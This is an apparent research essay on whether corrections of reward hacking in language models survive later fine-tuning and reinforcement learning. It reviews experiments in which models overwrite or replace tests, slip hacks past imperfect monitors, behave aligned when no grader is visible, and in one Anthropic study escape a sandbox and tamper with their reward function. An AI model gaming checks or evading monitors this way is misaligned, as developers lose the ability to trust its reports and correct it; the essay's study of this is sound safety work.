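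In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) instead looked at the whole course of retraining. They multiplied a model's safety score by its capability score every 100 steps and took the area under the curve. Including capability stops a broken model from looking safe. The TAR model revealed little dangerous knowledge, but it ranked last of eleven because its capability score was low. A corrected reward hacker needs a similar check, because a model that can no longer write code may also rarely cheat.

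Dahlgren and Muhamed argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps of retraining is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally unsafe. Whether it is also less risky depends on how much retraining its copies get. Averaging over the retraining curve gives every amount of retraining up to the limit the same weight, as if copies were spread evenly across those amounts. If every copy gets the full 500 steps of their test, the two models pose the same risk once retraining ends. If most copies get 100 steps, the difference in risk is larger than the average suggests.

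### Accidents and adversaries

The adversary in most of these tests wants the harmful behavior. But a company that trains a coding model on tasks with loopholes usually wants working code, and is often the first to be harmed when the model cheats, so results on accidental retraining are usually more relevant to reward hacking.

Qi and colleagues distinguish an average-case problem, in which ordinary users remove a safeguard by accident, from a worst-case problem, in which any adversary might remove it on purpose. A correction can help with the first problem but not the second. Hossain and colleagues tested one such safeguard, CRL, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After harmless fine-tuning, average harmfulness was 0.26 for the protected model and 0.35 for the unprotected one. After malicious attacks, it was 0.85 for both.

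A weaker attack used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, which is closer to what might happen if a few tasks in a large batch had loopholes. A safeguard called Booster, once tuned against this weaker attack, cut harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, no tuned safeguard brought harmfulness below 0.82. Someone looking only at the worst case would have dismissed Booster, though it might prevent many accidents.

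R is an average, so it works well for harms that add up across many copies, such as faulty code in ordinary software, but poorly when a single act could be disastrous. If a model checks the safety of other AI systems, one overwritten test might hide a dangerous fault, so the developer should look at the highest rate on any plausible route as well as the average. Reinforcement learning also makes accidents harder to distinguish from attacks, because a badly designed environment can teach cheating very effectively without anyone intending it.

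Worst-case claims need limits, because enough retraining can make almost any model do almost anything. Qi and colleagues compare such limits to the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a corrected model could likewise specify which kinds of retraining it covers and how much of each.

Even an average can be misleading if it gives the routes the wrong weights. The TAR results that Qi and colleagues reviewed were averages over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of fine-tuning on one dataset. LoRA, which needs few computing resources because it trains only a small set of added parameters, got past the safeguard but made up only two of the 28 attacks, a weight of about 7%. In the formula, its weight would be the share of people who retrain with it, which is probably much higher because it needs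 so few resources.

### Estimating R with unknown exposure

Developers rarely know how people will retrain their models. A company that offers fine-tuning can inspect its customers' data, but the developer of an open-weight model can't track most copies. Past use may also be a poor guide to future retraining. The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that once AI models can do the engineering needed to remove a safeguard, it mostly just raises the cost of removal. If AI also makes ordinary retraining cheaper, more people will probably do it.

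But the developer often needs only a rough estimate. In the example of models A and B, the developer only needs to know whether the share of retrained copies is above or below 13%. Suppose the developer knows only that the share is between 5% and 30%. At 5%, the expected rate is 5.25% for B and 3.4% for A, so choosing B is worse by 1.85 points. At 30%, the expected rate is 10.4% for A and 6.5% for B, so choosing A is worse by 3.9 points. A developer who wants to limit the largest possible mistake would choose B.

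Exposure doesn't affect the choice if one model's curve is lower on every route and at every amount of retraining, because that model has the lower R whatever the shares are. Developers also know most about their own next round of training. Nearly every copy of the next version will go through it, and developers can search its environments for loopholes beforehand.

Untested retraining data is harder to deal with, because a curve measured on one kind of data may not predict relearning on another, as with the secret in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*. Harmless data can also restore a behavior unexpectedly. Qi and colleagues retrained the TAR model on text that its own training had treated as safe to keep, and the model recovered much of the dangerous knowledge. Another safeguard, RepNoise, largely failed after training on 100 harmless examples.

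Che and colleagues compared how 65 models responded to 11 attacks and found that three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation. If that holds more widely, a few well-chosen tests could predict the results of most others. But all their models came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the behavior tested was answering biology questions. The two kinds of harmful fine-tuning also had quite different effects, while the effects of harmless fine-tuning were closer to those of simple prompt attacks. A developer should therefore measure at least one relearning curve on cheating data and one on unrelated data, as He and colleagues did.

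Untested routes limit how precise R can be. The cheating rate on those routes could be anything from 0 to 100%, so if 5% of copies take them, R is uncertain by up to five percentage points. That is more than the gap between models A and B in the example, whether 10% or 20% of copies go through the retraining.

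## Whether corrections survive fine-tuning by customers and other developers

Once a developer releases a corrected model, other people can train it on data the developer never tested.

### Who retrains released models

The developer of an open-weight model doesn't see how other people train it. A developer who keeps the weights private can still sell fine-tuning as a service, running the training on data that customers upload. For supervised fine-tuning, customers upload prompts and answers. For reinforcement fine-tuning, they upload prompts and choose a grader, which is a program or model that scores each attempt. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference lists the grader as one of the job settings. If a customer's grader has a loophole, the training can reward cheating even though nobody uploaded an example of it.

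OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service in 2026. Under the schedule in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, and those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can't start new jobs after January 6, 2027, though their existing models keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. Reinforcement fine-tuning probably ended sooner. McKay, in *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*, reported that OpenAI offered it on o4-mini, a small reasoning model. According to a customer's post in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, no other model supported it, and OpenAI scheduled o4-mini to shut down on October 23, 2026. Microsoft told customers who joined its Foundry platform by March 31, 2026 that they could keep fine-tuning GPT-4o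 until at least the end of September.

Outsiders who retrain models therefore increasingly retrain open-weight ones. Laurie Voss of the monitoring company Arize, quoted in a Tessl blog post, thinks a few companies such as Cursor and Cognition now train models more than ever, using continuous reinforcement learning on their own products, while most others have stopped training and adjust prompts and tools instead. If Voss is right, fewer organizations retrain models, but those that do use a method that can easily reward a hack.

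The people who use a retrained model may not be the ones who retrained it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes organizations that take fine-tuned models from public hubs such as Hugging Face without full information about how they were trained, and that may not repeat the original alignment training. Fine-tuning at one company could therefore undo a correction and cause problems at another company that uses the model.

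### How cheating gets into the data by accident

A company might fine-tune a coding model on its own agents' sessions, keeping only those in which the tests passed. If an agent overwrote the tests in some of those sessions, the company is training the model on cheating labeled as success. No one seems to have published a count of how often this happens.

A provider's filters probably wouldn't catch fine-tuning that brings reward hacking back. OpenAI's service for GPT-4o screens uploaded data for explicitly harmful examples, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), but a test function that always returns "passed" isn't explicitly harmful. With reinforcement fine-tuning, the uploaded data need not contain any answers, because the model writes them during training. To find the cheating, the provider would have to examine the grader or watch the model's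 attempts.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) shows how much the grader matters in reinforcement fine-tuning. Researchers used an internal version of the company's reinforcement fine-tuning service to train models on 6,000 prompts. Some graders rewarded insecure code or wrong advice, and others rewarded good answers. Nearly all the models trained with bad graders eventually reached the maximum score. The models trained with good graders never became misaligned. The researchers wrote the bad graders on purpose, but a customer's careless grader could reward the same kind of answer.

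### Retraining the hint-following cheater

The hint-following experiment by He and colleagues directly tests whether a correction for cheating survives later training. To train a model to cheat, they fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 2,000 questions, 80% of which came with a misleading hint. In the sample answers, the model noticed the hint partway through its reasoning, decided to follow it, and then resumed reasoning as if nothing had happened.

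They then corrected it with supervised fine-tuning on honest answers, with GRPO, and with PEARL, their variant of GRPO that starts some attempts partway through a cheating answer. They also tried prefix-SFT, which gives the model the beginning of a cheating answer and trains it to finish honestly. A fifth method, gradient ascent, directly lowers the probability of cheating answers while training on questions without hints to preserve normal ability. It worked badly, leaving a cheating rate of 44.7%.

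The researchers retrained the other corrected models in two ways. One test used the same 2,000 examples that had created the cheater. The other used 6,000 worked solutions to mathematics and coding problems, with no planted hints. The table shows how often each model switched from a right answer to the hinted wrong one:

| Correction | Before retraining | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 reasoning examples |
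|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | – | – | – |
| Supervised | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | – |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

After training on 2,000 cheating examples, the models corrected by supervised fine-tuning and GRPO cheated more than the original GPT-OSS-20B, which followed hints 26.1% of the time before anyone taught it to cheat. The PEARL model cheated slightly less than the original.

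The cheating came back in very few updates. The retraining used batches of 128 examples, so 500 examples took about 4 updates and 2,000 took about 16. Those 16 updates undid nearly half of the supervised correction, which had taken about 90. Creating the cheater had taken about 190 updates, with smaller batches than the retraining but the same initial learning rate.

Without a control, this is weak evidence of a hidden disposition, because the original model might also have picked up much of its cheating in the first 16 updates. The published table of retraining results has no row for the original model trained on the same cheating examples. *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, an earlier version of the paper by He, Jiang and colleagues, charted a curve for this control but did not state its values, so it's unclear from the table's rates whether the corrected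 models had a head start.

Someone concerned only with risk can use the rates as they stand, at least for retraining like this. But the test is harsher than most accidental retraining would be. A customer's data would contain different questions, probably different tricks, and a much smaller share of cheating than the test's 80%. The published rates also stop at 2,000 examples, so they don't show where the curves level off.

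### Whether PEARL removed more of the cheating

For estimating risk on GPT-OSS-20B, PEARL is the most durable correction in the table. It is less clear that PEARL removed more of the disposition to reward hack than the other corrections did, because its model started from a lower rate of hacking.

One way to allow for the different starting points is to compare odds, the chance of cheating divided by the chance of not cheating. After 2,000 cheating examples, the odds had risen about 9-fold for the supervised model and about 14-fold for the PEARL model. By this measure the PEARL model relearned faster, although its cheating rate rose by 20 percentage points, compared with 30 for the supervised model. Neither measure is obviously the right one for detecting a hidden disposition.

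The result reversed on Qwen3-4B, where the supervised model cheated less after 2,000 examples, so this is also evidence against PEARL being more durable in general. He and colleagues suggest that supervised correction did well because its data dealt directly with the hints. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same kind of data did not give supervised correction the advantage on GPT-OSS-20B. A developer would have to repeat the comparison on their own model.

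Some evidence suggests that the corrections changed more than the final answer. On 30 hinted questions, He and colleagues had another model read the reasoning without the final answer and judge which option it was heading toward. Among the cheater's correct answers, 33% followed reasoning that pointed to the planted option. After every correction, that share was 7% or less. The sample is small, and visible reasoning is only a partial guide to what happens inside a model, but there was no sign that the corrected models were still reasoning toward the planted answer and changing it at the end.

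The earlier version of the paper also tested whether a correction carries over to other bad behavior. Supervised training on one style of hint cut cheating on the other three styles to below 5%. But in a model that also had a planted habit of writing exploitable code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024, supervised training on all the hints did little to remove that habit, which still appeared 86% of the time. GRPO and PEARL reduced it to 41.5% and 46.5%, close to the original model's 45.5%, but most of this benefit disappeared when He and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters. So a correction that survives retraining on one hack may offer little protection when a customer's data teach a different one.

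### What the unrelated reasoning data did

Unrelated retraining also raised the cheating rate on GPT-OSS-20B, though by much less. The odds of cheating roughly doubled for the supervised, GRPO and PEARL models, so PEARL's lower final rate here comes almost entirely from its lower starting rate.

These smaller increases could still matter more in total. For the supervised model, the cheating examples added about 30 percentage points and the reasoning examples about 5. Reasoning data would therefore raise the expected rate more if copies received it more than about six times as often as cheating examples, which seems likely if most customers' data are clean.

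It is hard to say why the reasoning data had this effect, because the researchers didn't report what the same data did to the original model. That comparison is needed because the reasoning data can reduce cheating even where the correction failed, as it did with Qwen3-4B. GRPO without a supervised warm-up left this model cheating 74.8% of the time, with very poor accuracy. After training on the 6,000 reasoning examples, it cheated only 5.2% of the time, close to the rates for the models corrected by supervised fine-tuning (4.5%) and PEARL (4.0%).

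The rate of reward hacking after unrelated training may depend more on the new data than on how well the earlier correction worked. A small change in either direction is weak evidence about whether the model has a hidden disposition or the correction was deep.

### The insecure-code model and its control

The second model in the study by He and colleagues, trained on insecure code, gave harmful answers to 29.5% of open-ended questions. No feature of the prompt triggered these answers, so the researchers could not target a trigger as they had targeted the hints. They used 500 general safety questions with good answers instead. The table gives the rates of harmful answers when they trained the models on the insecure code again. In this experiment, GRPO and PEARL began with a round of supervised training.

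| Model | Before retraining | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never corrected | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Supervised | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Self-recognition | 5.2% | 14.1% | 25.7% |

PEARL did best by a wide margin, but its model may only have learned to write answers that the grader scored well, because GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, both supplied the reward during correction and judged the final answers. The researchers therefore had three other models judge the answers, and none put PEARL's rate above 1.4% at any point. On 48 new questions, PEARL's rate after 18,000 examples was 2.0%, compared with 10.4% for the supervised model.

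The first row seems to work as a never-trained control, though the paper doesn't call it one. The 18,000 examples are three passes through the 6,000 that had created the misaligned model. They brought the original model to 26.5%, close to the misaligned model's 29.5%.

From 2,000 examples on, the three models corrected with safety data learned the harmful behavior more slowly than the original did. But they had also been trained on good answers to safety questions, which could have hidden any tendency to relearn the behavior faster. A better control would give the original model the same safety training before training it on the insecure code.

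Self-recognition training is a partial substitute for this missing control. It corrects the model by teaching it to tell its own summaries from another model's, without any safety answers. The corrected model still had the history of bad training, but it relearned at almost the same pace as the original model. This is mild evidence against the idea that bad training gives a model a lasting head start in relearning. The comparison is imperfect because the self-recognition model's answers averaged only 63 out of 100 for alignment before retraining, compared with 83 for the original.

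In the earlier version of the paper, the supervised model had reached 9.6% after 500 examples and the original only 2.5%, though the supervised model later fell behind. In the later version, one of the three additional judges found the same order at 500 examples and the other two found the reverse. A disposition that remained after correction would produce this kind of early lead, and measuring only at 2,000 examples would miss it. But because the judges disagree, the evidence is too weak to show whether the lead is real.

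Judging by the table, a developer who went back to the original model would have a worse model on this route after either amount of retraining, unless they gave it safety training too. Training on unrelated data posed little danger in this case. After 6,000 reasoning examples, the supervised model's rate of harmful answers fell from 3.6% to 0.9%.

### Erosion by harmless data

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and researchers studying this correction noticed that harmless fine-tuning could weaken it. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and coauthors fine-tuned models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that this weakened the models' safety training even though nothing in the data was malicious. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same effect in Llama 2 and Mistral models fine-tuned on school mathematics, film-review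 sentiment and code.

Later work has confirmed that the effect can be large. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused nearly all harmful requests and fine-tuned them on just 100 harmless examples. In the worst case, the model then complied with 85.7% of harmful requests, while its other abilities suffered much less.

Researchers disagree about whether a few unusual examples cause most of the damage to safety training. *Follow the Gradient* cites a 2024 paper by He and coauthors in which 100 carefully selected harmless examples raised compliance with harmful requests above 70%, while 100 random ones raised it to only 13%. But in Guo and colleagues' experiments, random examples did about as much damage as those chosen to conflict most or least with the safety training. If Guo and colleagues are right, customers can't avoid the problem just by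 removing suspicious examples.

Training settings may explain part of the disagreement. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The higher rate weakened safety much more on most tasks, but it also usually gave better task results, so customers would have a good reason to choose it. Mistral, which had the weakest initial safety training, became much less safe even at the lower rate. Zhang and colleagues think earlier researchers called accidental damage to safety unlikely partly because they tested well-protected models at low learning rates.

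The loss of refusals can also be shallow. Guo and colleagues traced the signals for refusing and complying through the layers of a model after fine-tuning on harmless data. The refusal signal was still there, but the compliance signal had become stronger. A few safety examples brought refusals back, and starting the answer with a refusal-like phrase halved compliance without any training. Good behavior that returns quickly, like bad behavior that does, probably left something behind, and here the researchers could check by looking inside the model.

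These results don't apply directly to reward hacking. Harmless data nearly eliminated refusals in some of Guo and colleagues' models. But it only doubled the odds of cheating in He and colleagues' GPT-OSS-20B models, and it reduced harmful answers in the insecure-code experiment. The training method may explain some of the difference. The GPT-OSS-20B experiment used LoRA, and Guo and colleagues found that LoRA slows the early loss of refusals, though it protects less as the amount of data grows.

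Another possible reason is that harmless training lets a model drift back toward its earlier habits. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes a version of this in which fine-tuned models quickly regress because pretraining used so much more data. If this also applies to corrected hackers, the danger depends on how often the model cheated before anyone trained it to. The original GPT-OSS-20B often followed hints but rarely gave harmful answers, so drifting back would increase its cheating but add few harmful answers. Both predictions match the effects of training on the reasoning data. Qwen3-4B fits less well, since the original model followed hints 19.8% of the time but the supervised model's rate rose only from 3.9% to 4.5%.

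Test-overwriting would be a good case to try next. In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B almost never overwrote tests before training, so on this account harmless fine-tuning should hardly bring the behavior back, even if a few real examples of cheating would do so quickly.

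## How corrected hacks return in later reinforcement learning and continual learning

How fast a corrected hack returns in reinforcement learning depends heavily on how often the model still tries it, because training can only reward cheating that the model produces itself. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model can relearn to cheat from examples that somebody else wrote.

### How a rare hack becomes common

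Suppose a corrected model is trained on a coding task with a loophole. It samples several answers, and one of them overwrites the tests. That answer scores higher than the rest, so the update makes similar answers more likely. The model then overwrites tests slightly more often on later tasks, so training rewards the hack more often and reinforces it further.

The speed is easiest to work out in a simplified version with only two kinds of answer, hacks and honest attempts. Let p be the probability of a hack, and let the reward gap Δ be how much more a hack earns on average than an honest attempt. In each step, an idealized update multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by e^(η × its reward), where η is the step size, and then rescales the two probabilities so that they add to 1. The rescaling doesn't affect the odds, p/(1 − p), so each step multiplies the odds by e^(ηΔ). The logit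 of p is the logarithm of those odds, so after t steps:

logit p(t) = logit p(0) + ηΔt

Here p(t) is the relearning curve and p(0) is the residual rate. If one corrected model still hacks 0.09% of the time and another hacks 5% of the time, their starting logits are about −7.0 and −2.9. A rate of 50% has a logit of 0, so the first model needs about 2.4 times as many steps to reach 50%. This calculation doesn't depend on what the correction left inside either network, so a higher residual rate is enough to make relearning fast.

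In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B overwrote tests at a rate of 0.09% before any training. It then took 80 to 100 steps to learn the hack, measured to the point where hacks outnumbered correct answers in a training step. If a correction brought the rate back to 0.09%, and only the rate mattered, the model should take about as long to relearn the hack. If the correction only lowered the rate to 5%, the formula predicts that relearning would take roughly 35 to 40 steps.

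The number would probably be far smaller, because the formula assumes that training uses every kind of answer in exact proportion to its probability. Real training uses only the answers the model samples. A group of eight answers contains at least one hack 0.7% of the time if the model's hack rate is 0.09%, and 34% of the time if the rate is 5%. With the groups of 16 in *Steering RL Training*, the figures are 1.4% and 56%. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, that group gives GRPO no learning signal.

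The choice of update rule makes a large difference to the comparison. The table keeps the two kinds of answer and follows the average update, ignoring luck:

| Update rule | Steps from 0.09% to 50%, as a multiple of the steps from 5% |
|---|---|
| Idealized formula | 2.4 |
| GRPO with very large groups | 8 |
| GRPO with groups of eight | 38 |
| Plain policy gradient | 45 |

A plain policy gradient moves the logit by ηΔp(1 − p) in each step instead of ηΔ, so a rare hack hardly becomes more common at first. Standard GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in its group, which gives a rare success much more weight. But small groups seldom contain a rare success, so most of the effect of this extra weight is lost.

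Differences in starting rates can make relearning speed misleading evidence of a hidden disposition. Suppose a corrected model starts with a hacking rate of 5%, a never-trained control starts at 0.09%, and the corrected model reaches 50% twenty times sooner. With GRPO and groups of eight, the starting rates alone predict an even larger gap, although the idealized formula would make this one look like strong evidence that something survived the correction. A fairer test would train the control until it also reaches 5% and count its steps from there. If the corrected model is still faster, something other than its starting rate must be helping it.

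Very deep suppression of a hack should protect a model well against relearning it in reinforcement learning, because the model would rarely try it. At a rate of one in a million, a model producing 256 answers per step would try the hack about once in 3,900 steps. Supervised fine-tuning on cheating examples doesn't require the model to try the hack first. An overshoot like the one Kaleem found in some unlearned models could therefore make a correction last through reinforcement learning, even if fine-tuning on a few hundred written examples would still bring the hack back.

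The calculation ignores that answers share parameters, so rewarding one can change the probability of others that training never sampled. It also ignores that the reward gap changes as the model gets better at honest work. And a rate of 5% may be an average over very different tasks. If a model always hacks on one task in twenty and never on the others, only 5% of groups contain a hack, and every answer in those groups is a hack, so they would give GRPO no learning signal at first.

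### What sets the reward gap

An honest attempt earns a reward only when the model solves the problem, so hacking adds the most reward on problems the model can't solve. If a passed task earns 1, a failed task earns 0, and the model honestly solves a share s of the tasks, then the gap in average reward between a hack that always succeeds and an honest attempt is Δ = 1 − s. The gap is 0.8 for a model that solves 20% of the tasks and 0.1 for one that solves 90%, so by the idealized formula the hack takes eight times as long to return in the second model.

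In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) found this dependence in two small models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained both models on LeetCode problems and allowed them to rewrite the function that ran the tests, but didn't tell them to. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test.

For about the first ten steps, many answers rewrote the tests but still failed, because the new tests contained checks that the model's own code couldn't pass. The models then went back to trying to solve the problems honestly, but rarely succeeded. From about step 25, they rewrote the tests again, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could never fail, and this soon became the dominant behavior. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model.

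Wu and Tang switched to easier problems to test whether the models had returned to hacking because they rarely earned reward honestly. Phi kept solving the easier problems honestly and never went back to hacking, but Llama solved fewer of them and returned to hacking. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 shortened the honest period in both models.

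Nobody had corrected these models. They stopped hacking because their first attempts didn't work. Still, the experiment shows that hacking can recede and return within a few dozen steps because of the rewards, and that the returning hack may differ from the original. A developer who saw only the hacking rate fall and rise might assume that an old habit had resurfaced, when the model had partly learned a new hack. The general idea of rewriting the tests may have carried over from the first attempts, so the model may not have learned the new hack entirely from scratch.

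Corrective reinforcement learning usually works by making Δ negative, for example by penalizing hacks that a monitor catches. If the penalty equals the reward for passing, a caught hack earns 0 and a missed one earns 1. When the monitor catches a share c of hacks, Δ is (1 − c) − s, ignoring false alarms. For a model that solves 20% of its tasks (s = 0.2), catching 90% of hacks makes Δ −0.1, so hacking declines. Catching 70% makes Δ +0.1, so hacking increases.

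*Steering RL Training* describes a failure of this kind, in which the researchers deliberately gave a monitor the wrong answer 10% of the time. Around step 50 of one run, a few hacks got past the monitor, and the model ended up hacking often. Most runs in the project either stopped the hacking completely or ended with a hacking rate of 40% to 60%, so a correction that works in one run may fail in another with the same settings.

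The earlier penalties lowered p, but a later training run without the monitor can still reward hacks. When it does, the reward gap Δ is back to 1 − s, and only the low starting value of p delays the return of hacking.

Making loopholes rare in a training run discourages only hacks that replace honest work. Suppose a share h of tasks has the loophole and the model can't tell which ones. A pure hack earns an average reward of h and an honest attempt earns s, the share of tasks the model solves honestly, so hacking declines if s is greater than h. But a model can also write its best honest solution and overwrite the tests in the same answer. That earns s + h(1 − s), which is more than s however rare the loophole is. About 14% of the trained Qwen3-4B's answers did both. Tasks without the loophole don't discourage this kind of hack, because the function added to overwrite the tests has no effect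 there and doesn't lower the reward.

### Hacks that grow without direct reward

A behavior can also spread in reinforcement learning because it tends to occur in answers that score well for other reasons. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how an average trait changes under natural selection. Let z be a score for how strongly an answer shows a trait, such as 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise. Let ω be the probability of that answer after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait, T, then changes by:

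ΔT = Cov(ω, z)

The covariance is positive if the answers that gained probability were the ones that showed the trait, whether or not the trait helped them score. When z marks hacks, T equals p, and for a small idealized step the covariance is ηΔp(1 − p), the same growth as in the logit formula. The equation has a second term for traits measured inside the network, because an update can change how strongly the same answer shows them. This term is zero for traits visible in the answer itself.

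Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on an artificial set of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. They rewarded only answer quality and made a separate trait more common among either good or bad answers. The trait became more frequent in the first case and less frequent in the second. A trait that no answer showed could not grow, even if it would have correlated strongly with reward.

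They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model chose the correct option. They varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90%. After 100 updates, the models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test.

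That is directly relevant to the model studied by He and colleagues, which cheated by following hints. A later team could bring the cheating back by training the model on prompts where the user's suggestion is usually right, even with accurate grading and no loophole. Soubki and colleagues didn't start from a corrected model, so they didn't measure how fast the cheating would return. Screening such data for cheating wouldn't help, because it contains none.

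The equation closely matched the measured changes in this experiment, but this is a weak test of the theory because the equation follows from the definitions. A mismatch would mainly indicate a sampling problem. The equation also requires the probabilities after the update, so it can describe a hack's growth step by step but can't predict it before training.

A result in *Steering RL Training* may show the same effect. In some runs, the researchers used an error-free monitor to remove every hacking answer from the updates. The hacking rate should have stayed constant, but it rose slowly to 0.9%. The updates still included correct answers that also overwrote the tests, because these did not count as hacks. Such answers became more common, and the researchers think this raised the hacking rate. Penalizing the hacks instead of removing them kept the rate near zero.

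A corrected model could have the same weakness if it still overwrites tests in answers that happen to be correct. Its residual hacking rate may be near zero when only wrong answers are counted, but it would still enter its next round of training already doing most of the hack. Counting every attempt to overwrite the tests would reveal this before release.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) introduced a separate framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, which makes it possible to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. Researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. Knowing which pressure produced a corrected hack would help a developer tell a loophole that rewards cheating from a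 trait that spreads alongside good answers, because the two need different fixes.

### How often training environments have loopholes

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides the best public evidence on exposure to flawed training environments inside a large developer. By spring 2026, the company was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix.

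That figure includes broken tasks and faulty configurations as well as environments that reward hacks, and it counts environments rather than the amount of training each one supplies. The true number could be higher, because Anthropic says some flawed environments get past its detection. In some cases, automated monitors flagged an environment, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the warning and training continued on it.

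Even a small share of tasks with loopholes can matter in a large training run. Suppose a developer cleans its environments until only 1% of tasks have a usable loophole, and then trains on 100,000 tasks with 16 answers each. The model writes 16,000 answers to tasks with loopholes. If its hacking rate stayed at 0.09%, about 14 of those answers would be hacks. At 5%, there would be 800, and the rate would soon rise if training rewarded them.

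Anthropic has also noticed hacking during a training run, and in February it discarded three days of training on one model because of it. Few outside developers are likely to have comparable monitoring, so hacking could be more likely to go unnoticed when an open-weight model is trained further after release.

### What a model learns from many loopholes

A model trained on many hackable environments might learn a collection of separate tricks, or it might learn to pursue reward in general. This affects how well a correction holds. Removing one trick does little about the others, but a model that pursues reward in general could invent new tricks in any new environment that allows them.

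To see what its precautions had prevented, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that had either let a model cheat in an earlier training run or been found hackable in review. The resulting model would do harm to get high scores. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. It would also tamper with its own reward function and give advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model did nothing as severe in the security simulations, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

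The trained model appeared aligned when it saw no grader and had no way to earn reward by misbehaving. A developer who tested a correction only with ordinary conversations could therefore find almost no remaining cheating in a model that would cheat once a task showed how it would be scored.

Anthropic found that training on alignment environments could substantially reduce both the hacking and the pursuit of reward. Its summary gives no figures for the reduction and doesn't mention putting the corrected model back into hackable environments. Such a test could reuse the same 80 environments to train both the corrected model and, as a control, the model from before the hacking training.

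In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov got a milder result from two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used reinforcement learning alone and never told the models about the loopholes. Both models learned to hack reliably, and GPT-OSS even replaced the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success. But they found essentially no other misalignment, including in tests for sabotage and cooperation with malicious users.

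The hacking only partly carried over to new environments. The models attempted more hacks there than they had before training, but they often tried one exploit and gave up when it failed. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models mostly learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive for reward. They add that their training may have been too weak to produce such a drive, and that their environments were probably less realistic than Anthropic's. Kimi started with a lower tendency to hack and was harder to train to hack. One would expect this if the starting rate matters, but the researchers also had trouble finding good training settings for Kimi.

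One of their side experiments comes close to testing how a hack returns. Partway through training, they added a prompt that forbade reward hacking in the strongest terms. The hacking rate and the reward both fell, but soon rose again as training continued to reward the hacks. The tendency to hack had plainly survived the prompt, since a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters. The effects of corrective training might have lasted longer, but training would still have rewarded the hacks.

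In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the general drive directly. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user, preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. They then compared how often each copy used the style. If the copy trained to believe that the grader prefers the style uses it much more often than the other copy, the model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

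They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run with no safety training. The gap in the grader's favor tended to grow from early to late versions, while gaps between other authorities stayed small. In two honesty tests, the late version's behavior also depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. As a check, the researchers measured a GPT-OSS-120B model that Redwood Research had trained to hack. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

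*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the trend. So capability training can make a model more responsive to graders, but we don't yet have good reason to assume that it usually does.

A corrected hack could also return without being relearned. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehavior may change only a model's beliefs about what earns reward. Such a model would behave honestly wherever it expected the grader to penalize hacks. In a new environment with a grader that doesn't penalize them, it might hack often from the first step, even though its measured residual rate was low. Ordinary capability training could then make the problem worse even if it contained no loopholes.

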